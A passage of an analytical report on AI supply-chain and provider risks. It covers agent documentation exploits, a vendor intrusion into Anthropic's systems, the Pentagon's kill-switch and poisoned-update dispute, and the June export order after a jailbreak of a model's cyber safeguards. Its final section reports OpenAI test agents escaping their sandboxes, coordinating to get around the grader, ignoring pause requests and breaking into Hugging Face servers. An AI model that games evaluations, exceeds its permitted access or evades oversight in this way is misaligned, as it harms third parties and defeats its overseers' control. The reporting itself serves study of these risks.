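The second case began with out-of-date documentation. Many companies now publish files on their websites with instructions for AI agents on how to use their products. Researchers at an Israeli startup looked for such files on 6,214 web domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. On 120 sites, about 2 percent, a file pointed to a software package or web domain that nobody had registered. Anyone could have registered the name and controlled what agents found there.

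The researchers claimed a handful of the names and published packages that made any machine running them contact the researchers' server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company did so, and a few dozen more responses followed. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a news report of these results and predicts that attackers will exploit the weakness. The test showed that the packages ran, but not how much an attacker could have reached from each machine, which would depend on the permissions of the employee whose account the agent was using.

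The agents involved included Claude, OpenAI's Codex, and Hermes, which is made by the smaller developer Nous Research. Splitting work among all three would not have made a firm safer. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents treat suppliers' documentation as true and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

According to Krebs on Security, the firm Orca Security warns that intruders who have broken into a company by some other route could move through its network more easily by manipulating the AI agents the company already trusts.

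### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

AI providers are attractive targets for the same reason that Salesloft was. On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral months before. Chowdhary (2026) writes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program, which lets outside researchers probe the company's systems and report what they find.

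The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic uses for administration, sales, personnel and IT. The suppliers' names and the flaws are not public. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it had shut off Cathedral's access the same day. Anthropic thought Cathedral had overstated what the findings meant for national security and had not disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

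According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers' products. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12-hour figure therefore covers only the part of the search that worked. Cathedral, which builds AI security tools, partly for governments, benefits from a dramatic number, while Anthropic has a clear interest in making the incident look small. But the two companies agree on the main fact that outsiders' agents got into Anthropic's internal systems through software Anthropic had bought.

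Neither Chowdhary nor Le Monde Informatique reports that the agents reached anything that would have let them into customers' systems. In the denial Chowdhary reports, Anthropic does not specifically mention the tokens that customers store with it or the system that sends updates to Claude Code. Its statement about source code and weights is reassuring, but a thief would not need either to read customers' email.

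Intruders can also use business systems to reach more sensitive ones. The Drift thieves searched support records for passwords, and an intruder could search meeting transcripts and Slack messages the same way. It is unknown whether Cathedral's agents could have got any further. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of their activity, which suggests a longer search would have been risky for a real intruder.

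Cathedral's switch from Anthropic's own software to its suppliers' resembles what a criminal had done with AI earlier in the year. In February AWS described a Russian-speaking attacker, apparently with little skill, who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. Krebs on Security reports that the attacker moved on to easier targets after meeting good defenses. AI makes it easier to try many targets, and a large company has many suppliers. A firm that lets Anthropic's agent into its mailboxes therefore also relies, to some extent, on the security of whoever sells Anthropic its personnel software.

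More capable groups than Cathedral are likely to try. Anthropic said in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations.

### Are these only old weaknesses?

In *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion article for the technology site TechRadar, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Cosgrove attributes the problem to companies' poor management of permissions, which began long before they had agents.

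Much of the evidence supports this. Drift is a chatbot, but the thieves could have done the same with tokens from a calendar app. Cathedral's agents came in through ordinary office software. The old remedies would also have helped in the Drift case. A company that gave Drift access to fewer records, or kept passwords out of its support cases, had less to lose, and credentials that expire quickly would have been less useful to a thief who waited.

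The argument fits the Cline attack and the unclaimed packages less well. An ordinary program that sorts problem reports does not follow instructions written in them, but an agent may. Careless programmers also install the wrong package, and did so before agents existed, but they make different mistakes from one another. Thousands of copies of the same model reading the same file are likely to make the same mistake.

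Better management of permissions also does little to reduce the number of companies that depend on one supplier. Each Drift customer had an ordinary reason to connect a chatbot to its sales records. But because Salesloft held all the customers' tokens, even a customer that had granted only the narrowest permissions would still have had its token stolen with the rest. Large AI providers are in the same position as Salesloft, except that their customers' tokens also give access to mailboxes, shared files and code.

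## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over control after deployment

In March 2026 the Pentagon said it was worried about a supplier itself, whereas the Drift thieves were outsiders who had to steal a supplier's access. Officials at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered under oath that it had no way to do this. Two federal courts reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws.

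### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it thought that Claude was too unreliable to run weapons by itself and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic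 refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3 and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

### The claim and the sworn answer

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during combat if the company felt the military had crossed its red lines. He also thought the model could "drift," or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain backdoors. In a declaration to the San Francisco court on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter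 Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

Michael's main evidence was that an Anthropic executive had asked a military contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from a small news site, cites press accounts in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

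Michael also said that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations, referring to a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders offered at the meeting to consider exceptions to their red lines if the Pentagon called when it needed one. That would have given the company a say in some decisions through the contract, but no means of stopping the model.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, gave the company's detailed answer in a sworn declaration. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no further part in the deployment. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot log in to it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military types. The Pentagon's version does score each prompt for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring tool cannot block anything. Anthropic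 therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two limits on use, which were only promises in a contract.

According to Ramasamy, Anthropic cannot patch a model the way companies patch ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. Before the replacement, the Pentagon and the cloud companies involved test the new model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with what people would say. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

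The government offered no evidence against any of this. In his second declaration, a week after his first, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only new versions of the model. Courthouse News reported that a "remote kill switch" still came up at a hearing in Washington on May 19. But in the San Francisco case, the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern." They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" update.

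### Running models, new versions and refusals

Ramasamy's answer fully covers whether Anthropic can change or stop a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying that it can't. But the Pentagon controls those systems and had begun auditing Anthropic's technology for signs of tampering, and its lawyers never claimed that the audit had found any. The Pentagon's arrangement takes away nearly all of the six levers described earlier. Anthropic can still change the model, but only when the Pentagon agrees to install a replacement.

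Anthropic could not give the same answer to most of its business customers, because it hosts their agents or updates the programs on their laptops. Its commercial models also come with safeguards that monitor for harmful use in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggests malice, but the episode shows that a supplier's rules can unintentionally hinder a public agency's work.

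The answer only partly covers the next version. Anthropic decides how to train it, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Once installed, the model can refuse a task without any connection to Anthropic, because it learned to refuse in training. It could refuse during an operation that nobody at Anthropic had heard of. This is still a form of control, although Anthropic would have exercised it months earlier.

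Testing should reveal an ordinary refusal if somebody tries a similar task. It is a weaker defense against behavior that a supplier has deliberately hidden in the weights, which might appear only in circumstances the testers never thought of. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, pointed out that the government had produced no evidence that its own tests were inadequate. That was enough to decide the motion before her, but it doesn't establish how well the tests would work. Lin accepted that many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers an update that contained such functions.

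Ramasamy's answer also doesn't address a refusal to supply. Anthropic could decline to sell the Pentagon another version, and no technical arrangement would prevent that. The installed copy would keep working but would fall behind newer models. The Pentagon began using its special version of Claude in March 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defending computer systems. News outlets soon reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use it, less than two months after the president had told every agency to drop the company. The agencies evidently thought an older model was not good enough.

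Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which makes an abrupt withdrawal look unlikely. But this was only an offer, and a future chief executive might not repeat it. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, so he seems to have thought that suddenly losing Claude would hurt the Pentagon. He also told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. If it does, Anthropic's power to refuse would last only until the Pentagon had switched to one of them.

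### The ruling in Washington

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws that required Anthropic to bring its challenges in different courts. On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

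The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a risk, and relied on three facts. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things. This training had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked, presumably including in the CDC's case. The disagreement over the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. None of these facts depends on Anthropic having any secret access.

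The wording of the 2018 law made this possible. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, explains that the majority used dictionary meanings, reading "manipulate" as to arrange or control skillfully and "deny" as to decline to allow. Under those meanings, a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests does both. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

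Bot Mutiny also quotes the majority's reply to Anthropic's statement that it has no back door or kill switch. The majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." In other words, a customer can protect itself from its supplier by refusing all new versions, but it then loses most of what makes the product useful.

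This is a sound description of how a provider keeps influence over a customer it cannot reach directly, but it applies to every company that trains models. OpenAI, which announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place, also decides how to train its next model. In San Francisco the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, but argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If that is right, signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have changed the technical risk. The clause would settle which uses the supplier had agreed to, but the Pentagon would still have to trust the supplier to keep its word.

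Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage," and concluded that Congress meant deceptive, subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a supplier willing and able to enforce such restrictions is a certain manipulator rather than merely a risk. She expected whoever replaced Anthropic to face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the record of Congress's debates shows lawmakers had different threats in mind than the dictionary definition suggests.

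### The ruling in San Francisco

On August 27, Lin had ruled for Anthropic on the designation under the older law, Section 3252. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. She held that the law targets hidden acts and hacks, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by arguing in public about contract terms.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
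|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Control over what the product does, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |
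| Advance notice | The Pentagon owed it to Anthropic | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the two rulings can both be right about what counts as a supply chain risk. They are harder to reconcile on free speech, because the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted in the same dispute. Lin also reviewed more measures, including the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors have no dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's order.

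Neither ruling is likely to be final. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In the meantime, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while other agencies remain free to use it.

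### Caution or punishment

There is a reasonable case that the Pentagon was being careful. It has to rely on tests and the supplier's good faith to know what a model will do, and Anthropic had said openly that it builds its own values into Claude. If a commander discovered only in combat that the model would refuse a task, people could die. The government also argued that if it only stopped buying Claude, the model would remain in products that other contractors sell to the military. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with some subcontractors. The D.C. majority was more willing to defer, holding that the president and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

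The argument that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic rests on what officials said and did at the time. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal," and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company." Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Pentagon rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the negotiator, wrote this one. He did so on the first business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

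In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) calls the security allegations flimsy. Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing that a government that dislikes the model can just not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

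Caution explains why the Pentagon would stop relying on Claude, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop too, or why a company that sells trucks to the army should have had to cancel its Claude subscription. Officials who expected sabotage would also be unlikely to have threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying them, or to have kept negotiating with it after the designation. The wider measures therefore look like punishment. The narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is easier to defend as caution, although the same officials ordered it in the same week as the wider measures.

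In this dispute the government put far more pressure on Anthropic than Anthropic put on the government, although the Pentagon described the danger as a company with power over the military. A provider's limits on use also restrict what a government can do with its models, and the two limits that Hegseth wanted removed concerned weapons and the surveillance of citizens. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the announcements, and the company estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about making disputes with the Pentagon public. Another provider that receives such a demand may well give in quietly, and its customers might never learn that it had changed the model.

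## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might switch off Claude during a military operation. On June 12 another part of the government, the Commerce Department, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in the world that evening. It had taken the government only a few hours to use a provider's power to cut off service. Most customers went without the two models for almost three weeks. The damage seems to have been small, mainly because Anthropic's older models kept working.

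### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, blocks requests that might help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 blocks less, and Anthropic gave it only to a few vetted organizations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

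*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both sides' accounts of what came next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic thought the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The cloud companies that resell Claude also had to act. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

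The letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The letter did not explain how. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards.

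Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models, and all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials may have known more than they said, but the public evidence looks weak for an emergency order.

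### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many requests also come from customers' programs rather than from a person logging in. Another law firm's note, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that companies might have to control every internal tool and agent that sends requests to the models. When the invented wholesaler's customer-service program asks a model about a refund, the request does not show the citizenship of the employee who set up the program or of the customer seeking the refund.

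The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that this could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

With more time, the two sides found a narrower arrangement. On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Tech Policy Press reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Anthropic then had to check only which organization a request came from.

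Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and this classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, which then go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

According to Spencer Fane, Commerce's letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to inform the government of malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and the letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

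### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it. GitHub added Fable to its coding assistant, Copilot, on June 9 and suspended it on June 12 (GitHub, 2026). It had been introducing the model gradually, and business customers' administrators had to turn it on. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remained available in Copilot.

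For many customers, the obvious replacement was another Anthropic model. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, by Cosmic, a software supplier that offers Claude to its customers, describes agents and workflows moving automatically to Opus 4.8. Cosmic turned Fable back on as soon as Anthropic restored it, but work that had moved to Opus stayed there unless the customer switched it back. There are no public figures on how many Anthropic customers changed models or how long it took them.

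The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models while it was testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it.

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. It said the shutdown had left some of its programmers, Canadians working in Canada, unable to do their jobs, and in its complaint it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that Fable was "integral to building and operating its platform." These are a plaintiff's allegations, and it is hard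 to see how a three-day-old model could have become so important when Legion could still use Opus 4.8.

Most of the other complaints were about what might happen. More than a hundred technology executives wrote to the administration that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Both concerns are plausible, but the article reports no attack that succeeded because of the shutdown.

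### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty update from CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that investigated SolarWinds, had done far more damage two years earlier. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. On July 19, 2024, it sent customers a small file specifying what Falcon should look for. The file called for 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory outside the permitted range. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

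Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but some computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start many of these in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get roughly 99 percent of its Windows installations back online.

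Hospitals postponed operations and airlines grounded planes. Delta alone canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. The worldwide total must have been higher, since that estimate leaves out smaller firms and most foreign ones.

Some customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon in case a new one was faulty. Their choice applied to the program but not to the files that defined what it looked for, so it didn't protect them. A firm that delays updates to Claude Code is similarly exposed, because Anthropic can still change the model the program calls.

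### Why losing an agent has hurt less

The CrowdStrike file disabled the computers people needed for their work, while Anthropic's shutdown did not affect the computers, files or databases. If the wholesaler's agent had stopped sending payment reminders on June 12, an employee could have sent them. Anthropic could also restore Fable from its own servers, without a technician visiting each customer.

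Losing an agent would do more harm if the employees who used to do its work had left. Suppose the wholesaler had cut its accounts department from 20 people to five because the agent handled most invoices. Those five could not easily take over its work, and some might never have done it by hand. The harm would also come sooner if agents were approving payments or assigning ambulances, where a delay of an hour matters.

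Losing all of a provider's models would be much harder to work around than losing the newest two. Customers would need another provider's agent, with its own tokens, instructions and permissions. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check whether a substitute needs new validation or approval before they switch, which could slow regulated businesses in particular. Banks already have to plan for the failure of important suppliers, but many other firms do not.

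A second provider may also be little help if the US government causes the shutdown. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies, so the government could send all three the same letter at the same time. A foreign firm that wanted protection from this would need a supplier outside American control or a model it could run itself.

### How the government could act so quickly

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a license to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Kessler said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

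The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries.

It is doubtful that either covers ordinary use of Fable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users receive answers, not the model's weights or source code, so it is a stretch to say Anthropic has released the technology to them. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, but the essay notes that existing rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreign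 remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought the existing law was inadequate. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked Commerce whether it had followed the required process, in a letter from Representative Liccardo's office titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

Despite these doubts and its own disagreement with the order, Anthropic complied within hours on June 12, because violating export controls can be a crime. Legion sued 11 days later, and Commerce lifted the last of the controls a week after that. A government can therefore get weeks of compliance with an order that a court might strike down.

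The government may not need an order to limit a model's release. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after the administration asked it to. Kessler said AI companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

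Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, shows another place where a government could apply pressure. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue from January to September came through its cloud partners, Amazon and Google. An order to those two companies could therefore cut off a large part of Anthropic's business even if Anthropic refused to cooperate. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue. These figures measure how much Anthropic depends on other companies, and are weak evidence of how much its customers depend on Anthropic.

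### Could a government make a provider use its access?

An export control can forbid a company to supply something or require it to get a license first, but it does not let Commerce order Anthropic to open a customer's mailbox. Still, the threat of keeping the models offline gave the government leverage to get more than a shutdown. Anthropic changed how Fable responds to customers' requests and promised to report malicious activity. There are good security reasons for both, and Anthropic may well have been willing to do them anyway. But a government could use the same threat to ask for changes that customers would object to.

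Other American laws let the government demand a company's help directly. Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators with a warrant can obtain the contents of communications that a provider stores, and the CLOUD Act extends this to data held abroad. For an AI provider, this could include agents' transcripts and copies of customers' files. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in the version Congress passed in 2024, let the government direct a wide range of companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. These laws were not written for a company that holds credentials for thousands of other firms' systems, and it is unclear whether a provider would have to use a customer's token to fetch material it had not already stored.

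The closest precedent may be a 2003 case in which the FBI had obtained orders requiring an in-car assistance company to let it listen to conversations through a car's built-in microphone. A federal appeals court ruled for the company, but only because the listening disabled the emergency service that the driver had paid for. The court accepted that the wiretap law could require such a company to help. An AI provider could copy what an AI agent reads without interrupting the agent's work, so it might not have the same defense.

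Making a provider change its product is legally harder. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple, under the All Writs Act of 1789, to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock it. A judge in New York refused a similar request that year, and no appeals court settled the question. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work. But the Commerce Department's rules under that law let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform, and Anthropic could argue that it does not perform the service of secretly altering a customer's agent.

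American law therefore gives the government a stronger basis for using an AI provider's access to read other companies' data than for using it to act in their systems. Other countries' laws may differ. China's National Intelligence Law, for example, requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work, in terms broad enough to cover both.

Customers learned of the June order within hours because the models disappeared, and Anthropic could criticize it publicly the same evening. But surveillance orders often forbid the provider to tell anyone about them. A customer whose agent kept working normally would have no reason to suspect that the provider was passing what the agent read to a government.

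## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI didn't realize they were responsible until nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By contrast, when a government orders a provider to hand over a customer's data, somebody at the provider knows about it.

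### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to find out what safeguards a model needs, so for the tests it turns off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. In this round it launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no route to the open internet.

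Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Most of the agents that caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. About 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. These agents rarely gave up, and some began looking for help outside their sandboxes.

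The sandboxes all got their software from the same internal store, and agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the investigators work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI let the investigators examine its records on its premises for six days.

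The agents divided up the work. One handed out about 10 percent of the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents that were about to run out of computing budget agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results, so that other agents could learn from what happened. The agents also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and spread wrong theories. Wijk and colleagues still think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

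### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test had no second check on how an agent obtained its flag. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes such a check, and they spent days looking for a way around it. They hoped that material stored on Hugging Face would show them how the grading worked.

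The most common motive the investigators found was to get the grader's code, information about it or direct access to it. They used an AI model to sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and it found this motive in 97 of them. Many had several reasons, and 89 were also looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check the model's sorting carefully.

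On July 10 an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 took part, a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined.

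In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI's technical report says they ran commands on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging service.

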